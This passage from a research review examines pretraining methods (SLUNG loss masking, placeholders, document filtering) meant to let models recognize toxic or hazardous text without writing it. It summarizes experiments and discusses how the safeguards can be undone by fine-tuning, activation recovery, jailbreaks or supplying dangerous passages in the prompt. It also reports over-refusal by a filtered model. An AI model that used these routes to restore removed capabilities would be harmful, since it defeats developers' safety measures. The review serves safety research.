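Masking failed because it removed the masked words only as targets, and they did more damage as context. With the loss on "coat" masked, the model was no longer trained to write "coat", but it was still trained to predict "counted sixty beats" after reading it. Masking also removed about a tenth of all the training targets without supplying the correct words in their place. Having fewer targets may explain why GPT-2 ended up worse with masking than with no remedy.

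### From corrupted words to harmful ones

Yuan and colleagues used the same mask to stop wrong words from influencing the model. It achieved nothing, even with perfect labels, because the masked words still influenced the model as context. This failure doesn't count against SLUNG, which relies on that influence. The model can learn to read harmful words only if they affect its later predictions.

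Whether the influence is useful depends on how well the word fits the text that follows. Yuan and colleagues also built replacements that varied separately in how well they fitted the earlier and later text. When a replacement fitted the later text, making it more predictable from the earlier text slightly reduced its damage as context. When it did not fit the later text, making it more predictable increased the damage. A genuine insult usually fits the later text because the people who replied had read it. "Vermin" helps a model predict "moderators removed the post", while "coat" makes "sixty beats" harder to predict. Web pages sometimes place abusive comments next to unrelated text, and masked comments there might behave more like noise.

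The results therefore support SLUNG's premise that words can shape learning through context alone, but they provide little evidence about its benefits, because Yuan and colleagues measured loss on clean text. A model could do well on that measure and still recognize abuse poorly or write a great deal of it.

For the same reason, the flag's success does not mean that developers should flag harmful words instead of masking them. Flagging leaves the ordinary loss in place, so it would still train the model to write "vermin". The model would also predict the word before reading its flag.

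Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested something close to a flag on text that is actually hazardous. They put a special token before sentences about dangerous biology and trained the model on those sentences as usual, leaving only the token out of the loss. They then taught the model to answer dangerous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general and biology exams fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The method assumes that the developer controls both the parameters and the token, because the model keeps the dangerous knowledge. Much of the effect also comes from the refusal training, so it is hard to attribute the result to marking the text alone.

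Masking the marker may matter more than one would expect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a new token to mark unwanted text in a later stage of pretraining. It compares two 120-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether training masked the loss on that token. After both models were fine-tuned on risky advice, the one trained with the mask was markedly safer, though the reason is still unclear. In both methods, the mask covers only the marker, so the model still learns to predict the harmful sentences. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest trying a mask on the harmful words, so the model doesn't practise writing them, together with a flag that helps the model read them.

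## Toxic Reddit posts that the model reads but does not predict

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of SLUNG by giving OLMo 1B a final stage of training that included toxic Reddit posts. OLMo's developers had filtered toxic text out of its original training data. The SLUNG models recognized toxic comments better than the original model and wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way. They also recognized toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model, which is harder to explain.

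### Five versions of one model

Wang and colleagues reran the last 1,020 steps (4 billion tokens) of OLMo 1B's original training run, replacing randomly chosen documents with Reddit documents from March to December 2023. The Reddit documents had all failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. They made up about 212 million tokens, or roughly 5% of the total.

A document can fail such a filter because of a few sentences, so Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to score each sentence from 0 to 1. About 97 million of the Reddit tokens were in sentences that scored below 0.0001 ("not toxic"), 81 million in sentences between 0.0001 and 0.99 ("possibly toxic"), and 34 million in sentences above 0.99 ("definitely toxic"). The definitely toxic sentences made up 16% of the Reddit text and less than 1% of everything the model read in this stretch. This mixture suits SLUNG because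 almost half of the Reddit text is harmless sentences, which the model can learn to predict with the toxic sentences still in its context.

| Model | Not toxic, 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M tokens | Definitely toxic, 34M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Trained normally | Dropped | Dropped |
| Toxic baseline | Trained normally | Trained normally | Trained normally |
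| Masked SLUNG | Trained normally | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Trained normally | Trained normally | Penalized |

The control is the finished OLMo 1B, with no Reddit text added. Wang and colleagues trained each of the other versions three times, with a different data order and a different selection of Reddit documents each time.

Comparing Masked SLUNG with the low-risk baseline is the cleanest test of how a model is affected by text it reads but isn't trained to predict. Both models learned to predict the same group of Reddit sentences, but only Masked SLUNG also read the more toxic sentences around them. Masked SLUNG and the toxic baseline read the same text and differ only in whether the loss included the 115 million tokens outside that group.

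Unlikelihood SLUNG has no matching baseline. It was trained normally on 81 million possibly toxic tokens that the low-risk baseline was not trained on, so a difference between the two models could come from the extra text, the penalty or both. Isolating the penalty would require a model trained on the same low-risk and possibly toxic text, with the definitely toxic sentences removed.

### Recognition and generation

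Wang and colleagues measured recognition with last-layer probes on CivilComments, averaging the AUROC of three probes per model. They measured generation by using Perspective to score one greedy continuation of each of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

Both sets of scores appear only in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, with no table of values, so the ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps. The control wrote the least toxic text and had the worst recognition. The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model, including both SLUNG models, which also had better recognition scores than the baseline.

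Wang and colleagues describe this as a new Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model they tested beat the SLUNG models on one measure without doing worse on the other. The control is also on that frontier, because no other model wrote less toxic text. A developer who cares only about output would still choose the control. Their summary that SLUNG improves recognition "without increasing" generation may be only approximately true.

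Two features of the design make the results more convincing. One classifier selected the toxic sentences and a different one scored the output, which makes the experiment less circular than Longpre and colleagues'. The recognition test used comments from news sites, while the added toxic text came from Reddit, so what the models learned carried over to a different kind of discussion.

The generation scores are less certain. Researchers at DeepMind (2021) found that Perspective became less reliable after they applied methods for reducing toxicity. As the methods got stronger, people judged fewer of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be toxic. If the same happens with SLUNG, Perspective would exaggerate how much toxic text the SLUNG models still write. But DeepMind also found that sarcasm and quoted abuse were hard even for people to rate, and Wang and colleagues reported no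 human ratings.

Using one continuation per prompt is probably a bigger limitation. If a model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 and a harmless word 0.4, greedy decoding always picks the harmless word. Most deployed models instead sample from these probabilities, so they would often write the insult.

### Why harmless Reddit text was not enough

Wang and colleagues separated toxicity from informal style better than the HateBERT and 4chan experiments did. They trained their low-risk baseline on harmless sentences from the same Reddit discussions as the other models, and it did not get better at recognizing toxic text. Familiarity with Reddit is therefore unlikely to explain the SLUNG models' gains.

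Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to read genuinely toxic content to learn to recognize it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the filtering for the low-risk baseline removed much more than abuse. Its cutoff of 0.0001 is extremely strict. The 81 million possibly toxic tokens above it, more than twice the number of definitely toxic tokens, may include a lot of ordinary arguments, mild swearing and discussion of religion or sex. The masked model could have learned from reading these.

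Removing toxic sentences also leaves gaps in conversations. If someone writes "People like you should be run out of this town" and another user replies "He has lived here for thirty years", the low-risk baseline may train on only the reply, whose point is lost without the first comment. The masked model reads the whole exchange, so part of its advantage could come from reading coherent conversations. Wang and colleagues could test this by replacing each toxic sentence with a polite one that fits the replies.

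Despite these problems, this is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to recognize toxicity from text it isn't trained to predict. The masked model got no more training in predicting Reddit posts than the low-risk baseline did, yet it got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

### Why masking might beat ordinary training

The toxic baseline scored lower in recognition than both SLUNG models, although its training should have given it an advantage. It read the same posts as the masked model and learned to predict the same harmless sentences after them. It also learned to predict the toxic words, which should help a model represent them.

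One possible explanation is the choice of layer. In this kind of model, the last layer's output at each word is used only to predict the next word, while the processing of later words draws on earlier layers. In the toxic baseline, training on a toxic sentence shapes the last layer's output to predict the next toxic word, which may leave less room for information about the text so far. In the masked model, that output is not trained to make this prediction. The probe might so find toxicity more easily in the masked model even if both models understand the comment equally well.

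In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models and found that information about the toxicity of the input was strongest in the lower layers. A last-layer probe could therefore easily underestimate how much information about toxicity a model contains in its lower layers. Fitting probes to every layer of the toxic baseline and the masked model would test this and take little compute, but Wang and colleagues report only the last layer.

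Waldis and colleagues also found that models that strongly encode the toxicity of their input tend to write less toxic text. The SLUNG models fit that pattern. If the link is causal, better recognition might be one reason for their less toxic output, and the two scores would not be fully independent.

Toxic words may also be more surprising to the masked model. It has read them but was not trained to predict them, so they might produce unusual activations that a probe can detect. Rathi and Radford suspected something similar when their filtered models could still distinguish medical words from others. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though, because toxic words should be at least as surprising to the control and the low-risk baseline, and both did worse than the masked model.

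Unlikelihood SLUNG's result has a more direct explanation. Its loss rewards the model for raising the probability of the next word in most sentences and lowering it in definitely toxic ones, which the model can do well only if it can tell the two apart. The penalty therefore trains the model to imitate the toxicity classifier, and this training acts directly on the layer that the probe reads. Masking does not train the model to make this distinction, so the two versions of SLUNG may have beaten the toxic baseline for different reasons.

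Nobody has tested these explanations. Chance is another possibility, because three runs per method are few for comparing models trained on similar text.

### More toxic text

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens. They trained on 1 billion tokens in total, so the toxic documents went from 2% to 32% of the data. (They mention four models per method but list five amounts: 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 million.)

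With more toxic data, both the toxic baseline and Masked SLUNG consistently got better at recognizing toxic text. Their output also became more toxic, but the increase was much smaller for Masked SLUNG. Both versions of SLUNG offered a good tradeoff between recognition and toxic output when the amount of toxic data was low, but only Masked SLUNG still did when it was high.

The rise in the masked model's toxic output shows that masking doesn't fully prevent a model from learning to write toxic text. Some toxic sentences probably scored below the cutoff, so the model learned to write them. It also trained on harmless-looking replies from hostile threads, which may have made its own writing more hostile. Training on more Reddit text would strengthen both effects.

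Wang and colleagues tested only a few amounts of high-risk data, with one training run at each, which is limited evidence for their suggestion that the results point to scaling laws for such data. The general trend is believable, because Li and colleagues found that recognition rose with the share of 4chan posts, but the results can't show how much masked text a developer should use.

### Effects on ordinary text

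Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity (lower is better) on unseen text from Dolma and from non-toxic Reddit documents.

| Model | Dolma | Non-toxic Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Not reported | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

The Dolma scores are nearly identical, so neither version of SLUNG noticeably harmed general language ability. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because about 95% of the training text came from Dolma.

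The Reddit scores are more informative. Masked SLUNG did as well as the low-risk baseline, within the reported margin of 0.07, so reading toxic sentences as context did not make the model worse at predicting harmless ones. The toxic baseline did slightly worse than both, perhaps because it had learned to predict abuse in harmless text.

Unlikelihood SLUNG did even worse, giving the correct next word a typical probability about 4% lower than the masked model did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style even in harmless text. The model still predicted Reddit text better than the control did. The researchers recommend masking when a developer wants the model to write harmless text of the same kind as the risky text.

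### After instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues also trained each model to follow instructions, using 150,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public collection. Every model's recognition score improved, including the control's, and the SLUNG models stayed on the Pareto frontier.

The test covers only a short, mild form of post-training and leaves out preference training such as DPO, which had the larger effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that preference training could change the comparison. The researchers estimated how much each of a model's weights contributed to answering harmful requests, then set the most important ones to zero unless harmless tasks also relied on them. Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers,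 even when the researchers used methods that normally get around a model's refusals. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks.

Recognition and generation can therefore become separate inside an ordinary model, even if it reads harmful text in the usual way during pretraining. But Orgad and colleagues found this separation mainly in models that had been through safety training. In a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints, it emerged gradually and was clearest after preference training. Later safety training might give a model like the toxic baseline much of the same separation, which would leave less for SLUNG to add. A SLUNG model might also gain more from that training than the baseline would. The two studies also measure different things, since a model can refuse to help write malware and still continue a rude sentence rudely.

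### Invented authors with masked names

Wang and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can discuss something it has not learned to write. It used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, whom the model could not have learned about anywhere else. Wang and colleagues treated the authors' names as the high-risk text and everything else as harmless. They wanted a model that knew facts about each author but did not write the name, as a developer might want with copyrighted material.

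They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone for three epochs, then used the questions as prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each response was fully correct, or at least contained some correct information not already in the question. The figures are averages over three runs, except those for the original model.

| Model | Responses containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
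| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Masking cut the use of names from 34.3% to 4.1% of responses, but it also lowered the share of fully correct answers from 28.2% to 20.8%. The original model scored 3.5%, so the masked model kept about 70% of the gain from direct training. The two versions of SLUNG were about equally accurate, given how much their scores varied between runs.

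One of the invented authors, Roshni Rahman, writes chick lit about women's issues and personal growth. When asked what she was best known for, the original model called her an actress, model and producer. The masked model answered that she was best known for chick lit, and referred to her only as "she". It had connected the name in the question with facts from the training text, and could state those facts without writing the name.

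The original model had never read about these authors, but it used names most often because it copied them from the questions. The masked model mostly stopped copying them. Wang and colleagues found this notable because masking never penalizes a name, and they suggest that removing the incentive to write a name was enough to stop most of the copying.

The mathematics of the masked loss gives a more specific reason. Suppose that at a certain point in a sentence, token x comes next with frequency p(x), and that masked tokens account for a share r of all cases. Training at that point has the lowest loss when the model's probabilities are

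q(x) = p(x) / (1 − r) for an unmasked token, and q(x) = 0 for a masked token

Masked tokens don't count towards the loss, so training pushes the model to shift probability from them to the tokens that do. If 60 out of 100 similar sentences continue with a name, 30 with a pronoun and 10 with "the author", ordinary training pushes the model towards those shares. If the names are masked, the model learns only from the other 40 sentences, so training pushes it towards 75% pronouns, 25% "the author" and no names.

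Masking a name therefore does not train the model to make it more or less likely at the place where it appears, but training on the alternatives in similar places does make it less likely. Real contexts rarely repeat exactly, which may be why the model still produced some names.

This matters for toxicity, where Wang and colleagues masked whole sentences. At the end of a harmless sentence, the model trains on harmless continuations and never practices starting a toxic one. Every word inside a toxic sentence is masked, so the model isn't trained to turn that sentence in a better direction. A model trained this way might avoid starting abuse but still finish abuse that a user has started. Separate scores for the toxic and harmless prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would help check this.

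### What the missing names reveal about recognition

Masking gave better recognition than ordinary training in the toxicity experiment, but less accurate answers in the experiment with invented authors. It therefore seems more doubtful that masking has a general advantage. The different measures may explain the reversal, because one experiment probed the last layer and the other asked the model questions. The reversal may instead come from the tasks, because telling a rude comment from a polite one takes much less detailed knowledge than remembering where an author grew up.

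The lost accuracy may be partly due to where names appear in the training answers, because a masked name can help the model learn only what comes after it. One answer says that the author's parents were a counsellor and a professor before it names her as Evelyn Desmet. Masking her name removes the only prediction in that sentence that would link it to her parents. With ordinary training, the model at least learns to predict the name from the facts.

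The judge, GPT-4o, may also have marked the SLUNG models down unfairly by sometimes treating a missing name in their answers as missing information. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against their own on 15 responses, but all of these came from the directly trained model, so the check would not have caught this error.

The experiment supports the idea that a model can discuss a subject without writing a particular word, but names are an easy case because the developer can list them all in advance and a pronoun can usually replace a name without loss. A journalist who asks what a councillor said, however, needs either the sentence or a good account of it, and "he said something offensive" would not be much use.

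The name results also suggest that masking does not teach the difference between using words and mentioning them. The masked model avoided repeating an author's name from the question, even though doing so would have been harmless. A moderation model trained this way might recognize a slur but struggle to tell a user which word broke the rules. This is a guess based on the behaviour with names, since Wang and colleagues did not test explanations of harmful text.

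### Uses and attacks that Wang and colleagues did not test

The most important missing experiment is training from scratch. Wang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on what full pretraining with SLUNG would achieve, since their models read toxic text only in the last stretch of training. They may be right, but full pretraining could also do worse. They tested the models soon after the Reddit text, and recent training data can have a stronger effect than the same data spread over a whole run. Full pretraining would also give the model many more toxic sentences that the classifier had missed.

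The experiments used only one model size, about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Larger models might learn more from masked text, because they make more use of earlier words when predicting later ones. They might also learn more from the sentences that a classifier misses. Results at one size are a poor guide to results at another in this area. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* had success confining unsafe behaviour to a marked context in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

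Wang and colleagues used probes to test whether the models recognized toxic comments, even after instruction tuning, and never asked the models directly. This is understandable for the pretrained versions, because small models answer such questions badly. For the instruction-tuned versions, asking would have been a natural test and much closer to what a moderator does. They also did not fine-tune the models as classifiers. A masked model's advantage might shrink once every model has trained on thousands of labelled comments, and no result so far rules this out.

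Jailbreaks are untested too, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A masked model has read the harmful text, and Yuan and colleagues cite later work by Kosireddy and Lucas that found a masked word's identity remains in the model's activations, so an attacker may be able to recover it. Fine-tuning is an even simpler attack on a model with public parameters. Orgad and colleagues found that training on harmful examples largely restored the answers they had removed, even though the responsible weights were gone.

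*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows how researchers could measure this for SLUNG. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents from web text and pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one penalty step, which made some of the removed documents less probable. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with penalty steps.

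That is a twentyfold increase, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the model read in pretraining. A masked SLUNG model may be easier for an attacker to retrain because it has no penalty to slow the retraining.

Like Unlikelihood SLUNG, *DETER* lowers the probability of unwanted text, but its effect on knowledge was quite different. Glarou and Jaggi's models became much worse at giving correct medical answers, as intended, while Wang and colleagues' penalized model got better at recognizing toxicity. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi penalized whole documents, so in those training steps the model had no harmless words to predict using the medical ones. Penalizing only the medical words did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology, but it also made the model easier to retrain.

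Unlikelihood training may be a reasonable choice for abuse, because a model can assign low probability to an insult and still recognize it as one. It may be a poor choice for knowledge that the model needs to explain. A model that assigns low probability to every true medical sentence, for example, can't answer medical questions.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either SLUNG experiment. Yuan and colleagues cite SLUNG but tested masks on corrupted words in ordinary text, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* masks only a single marker. Rathi and Radford ran the closest later test of masking unwanted text throughout pretraining, but they used medical text and were trying to remove an ability that Wang and colleagues would have wanted to keep.

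## Medical text masked from the loss or hidden from view

Wang and colleagues masked toxic sentences so that a model would still learn to recognize them. Rathi and Radford used the same mask for nearly the opposite purpose, to train models that knew as little medicine as possible. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for subjects such as biological weapons. Models small enough for them to train would have known too little about those subjects for any loss of knowledge to be noticeable. Their filtered models could hardly answer medical questions but could still recognize them as medical.

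### Three ways to withhold a subject

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

A classifier labelled each token as medical or non-medical using the text on both sides of it, since a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then compared an unfiltered model with three kinds of filtered model. For the masked models, they kept the medical tokens in the input but excluded them from the loss. For the placeholder models, they replaced each medical token with a special token and excluded that from the loss too. For the third kind, they removed whole documents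 that a separate classifier judged to be medical.

Masking leaves the text coherent, but the model may learn something about the medical words by reading them. Placeholders prevent this but leave gaps in sentences. Removing whole documents is less precise than either method. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and the document classifier flagged 18%, so at least 59% contained some medical text and stayed in the corpus. In the flagged documents, only half the tokens were medical.

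To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers as well as each filtered model did. For the largest models, removing documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30, and using placeholders was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of over 7,000.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying the mask until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective on this measure. Starting earlier might also have reduced the toxic output of Wang and colleagues' masked models, though their base model had already trained on filtered text, which leaves less room for improvement.

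### Telling medicine from other subjects, and neurology from infections

Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes on about two million tokens to distinguish medical tokens from non-medical ones. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered model. The gap was widest for small models trained with masks or placeholders, and it closed as the models grew.

A second set of probes classified documents from the medical preprint server medRxiv as being about neurology or infectious disease. The masked and placeholder models did substantially worse than the unfiltered model, and also worse than the model trained without medical documents. They still separated documents in either field from non-medical text about as well as the other models did.

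Rathi and Radford ran this second test only on models with 61 million parameters. The first kind of probe also did worst on small models, so performance on the finer distinction might recover with size too. They had already trained models 30 times larger, and fitting the same probes to those would have taken little extra work.

Moderators depend heavily on distinctions within a subject. How a vaccine works and how to make a virus spread faster are both virology questions, so a model that recognizes only the subject has to refuse both or answer both.

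### Training the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford also tested whether they could teach the models to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of common health searches, paired with one-sentence refusals. The training data also included everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, paired with normal answers. They repeated the training with three random seeds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the refusals on new questions from both sets.

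Compared with the unfiltered model, the placeholder model refused health questions twice as often and the masked model slightly less often. Neither showed a notable increase in refusals of harmless requests. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

A rate can't exceed 100%, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions, even after being trained to refuse them. The fine-tuning was evidently too light to teach the rule reliably, and heavier training might narrow the differences between the models.

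How often the document-filtered model refused harmless requests also depended on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused harmless requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions. The placeholder model still did far better, and the masked model matched the unfiltered one.

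These results weaken the case for letting a model read text it is not allowed to write. The masked model had read the medical text but was no better at refusing than the unfiltered model, and the placeholder model, which had not seen most of that text, refused better than both. But refusal is an imperfect test of recognition, because a model that has no good answer to give may be easier to train to refuse, whether or not it represents the subject clearly.

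### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

Longpre's and Li's teams both found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at detecting toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that their own results don't contradict this. They think a filtered model can identify medical questions by distinguishing tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic passages are made mostly of words that also appear in harmless text. Even strict filtering leaves words like "run", "out" and "town" in the training data.

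The weak performance on neurology and infectious disease fits this explanation. If both subjects are unfamiliar, unfamiliarity doesn't distinguish them. The success of the placeholder model fits too, since medical words were less familiar to it than to any other model.

The masked model had never been trained to predict medical words, but it had read them, and it gained nothing in refusal training. The placeholder model apparently benefited from not having read the words, so "unread" may describe the useful signal better than "untrained".

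The explanation fits toxicity less well. Slurs are unusual words, and a strict filter makes them rarer still, so by this explanation a filtered model should have more trouble with hate expressed in ordinary language than with open abuse. But in Longpre and colleagues' results, filtering hardly affected scores on ToxiGen, where much of the hate is implicit. These results don't support the explanation, though fine-tuning on labelled examples may have hidden the pattern.

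The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Strict filtering lowered the toxicity probe score only modestly in Welbl and colleagues' study, and the medical probe scores in Rathi and Radford's study also fell slightly. The larger disagreement is between results on different tasks. Rathi and Radford cite the toxicity studies as evidence that filtering makes correct refusals harder to teach, but neither Longpre's team nor Li's trained its models to refuse a category of question.

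Harmless requests full of rare words would be a more demanding test than Alpaca, whose everyday instructions would hardly reveal whether the placeholder model refuses whatever looks unfamiliar. If it does, it would probably also refuse questions about obscure minerals or medieval falconry. Questions about biology would also be useful, because they share some vocabulary with medicine and the model is supposed to answer them.

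The most direct test would use placeholders for toxic passages and repeat both the probes and the refusal training. Until someone does that, the explanation is plausible but unproven. It is still a good reason not to treat the medical results as evidence that a filtered model can moderate abuse.

### What was left of medical discussion

Filtering nearly eliminated the models' ability to discuss medicine. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. They showed no noticeable loss in science and other subjects outside biology, while masks and placeholders slightly reduced performance in those subjects.

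Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade free-response answers to health questions. In the main text, they report that answers from the models trained with masks or placeholders were four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. But the caption of the accompanying figure gives a drop of up to 20 times for correctness and three times for relevance and coherence.

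The grading instructions were also lenient: an answer counted as correct if its statements were true, even if it did not address the question. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, can be corrected, the masked model gave advice about vegetables and exercise, much of it true, but did not answer the question.

Other sample answers were plainly wrong. The masked model attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and called a blood clot in an artery a type of infection. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it compared temperatures below freezing. The model trained without medical documents at least connected botulism with contaminated food. The samples cover only five randomly chosen questions, but they are consistent with the grades.

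The masked model could write surprisingly little about medicine, even though its input included medical text throughout pretraining. In the experiment with invented authors, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' masked model kept most of the gain in correct answers. The results probably differ because the masks cover different kinds of words. Masking an author's name leaves the facts about her as training targets, whereas Rathi and Radford designed their labels to cover whole medical phrases, such as "insert the catheter", which contain the facts themselves.

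Masking only slurs should do much less damage to the model's ability to discuss them, because it still learns to predict what people say about them. If every sentence of an argument about immigration were masked, the result might be closer to the medical one.

An independent run by Glarou and Jaggi makes the case for placeholders look less clear. They trained some models with placeholders for medical tokens and others without medical documents, then measured how much higher the loss on correct exam answers was than an unfiltered model's.

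| Model size | Medicine, documents removed | Biology, documents removed | Medicine, placeholders | Biology, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Placeholders damaged medicine more than loss masking did at every model size, but they also damaged biology more. In the largest models, the loss on medicine rose about three times as much as the loss on biology under both methods (3.04 against 1.01 with placeholders, and 1.27 against 0.44 with loss masking). By this measure, placeholders seem to filter more strongly but not more precisely. Rathi and Radford found token filtering more precise when they matched the damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi did not match it, so the two results can both be right.

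### Abilities that a test may miss

A model that scores near chance on an exam may still have learned something useful. The clearest example in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) comes from chess. Marosi and Antal trained models on written records of games and masked the loss on every move made while the player's king was in check. The moves stayed in the text, so the models read them but were never trained to predict them.

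When the king was in check, a masked model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check but would otherwise have been legal. A normally trained model put 2% on such moves. By that measure, the masked model had not learned that it had to escape check. But it could still choose a good escape. When Marosi and Antal considered only the legal replies, its top-ranked move was the one actually played in 64% of positions with more than one legal reply, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance.

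The model quickly learned what it was missing once Marosi and Antal removed the mask and continued training. The first million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model would have needed to reach their target, moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check. They found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on very little code in the programming language Rust. It regained the language with a small fraction of the data.

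The hidden ability does not seem to have come from reading the masked moves. Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move that was actually played as the top legal reply 65% to 68% of the time, close to the 68% to 71% of normally trained models. They had learned most of what they needed from ordinary chess. A model may likewise learn medicine from general biology and everyday writing about health, in which case some of what a masked model knows would not come from the masked text.

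Rathi and Radford's attacks suggest that a model retains something from text it reads, even if it isn't trained to predict that text. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, which tries to erase a subject after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as much and the placeholder model 13 times as much. An attacker would therefore need about four times as much text to retrain the placeholder model as the masked one.

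That is a disadvantage of masking for a developer who publishes a model's parameters. Masking also produced no better refusals in these experiments. The argument for letting a model read about a dangerous subject would have to be that it learns to make finer distinctions within that subject, but the masked model did badly at those too, at least at the smallest model size.

### Filtering text about weapons

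Two studies from 2025 filtered text closer to the real concern. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

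(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model kept the other two thirds. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, prose, code or general knowledge, but the filter's effect was small. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, which limits what the experiment can show about larger models.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that tests on synthetic documents may not show how well a classifier will filter real web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, was the best of their classifiers on synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used a prompted classifier to double-check what a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents.

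O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found a larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, which amounted to 8.4% of the main corpus. Models trained on the filtered data scored at chance on questions about the subject when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Their general ability did not suffer noticeably.

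The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. This is only about 0.05% of the pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues call it a modest amount in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be the harder thing for an attacker to obtain. The dataset they used and its accompanying test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract, but when the prompt included it, they answered well, as the unfiltered model did. A chatbot with a search tool could fetch such passages itself.

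O'Brien and colleagues prevented this with "circuit breaking", further training that disrupts a model's activations when it processes a chosen subject. The combination held up when an attacker only supplied passages, but failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

The same weakness is partly an advantage for moderation. A moderator is always given the text, so it may not need to have memorized the subject to follow what the text says. But O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract, while judging whether a laboratory procedure is dangerous often takes knowledge that the procedure doesn't supply. Neither team tested whether its filtered models could tell a dangerous request from a legitimate one.

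### Knowledge and behaviour

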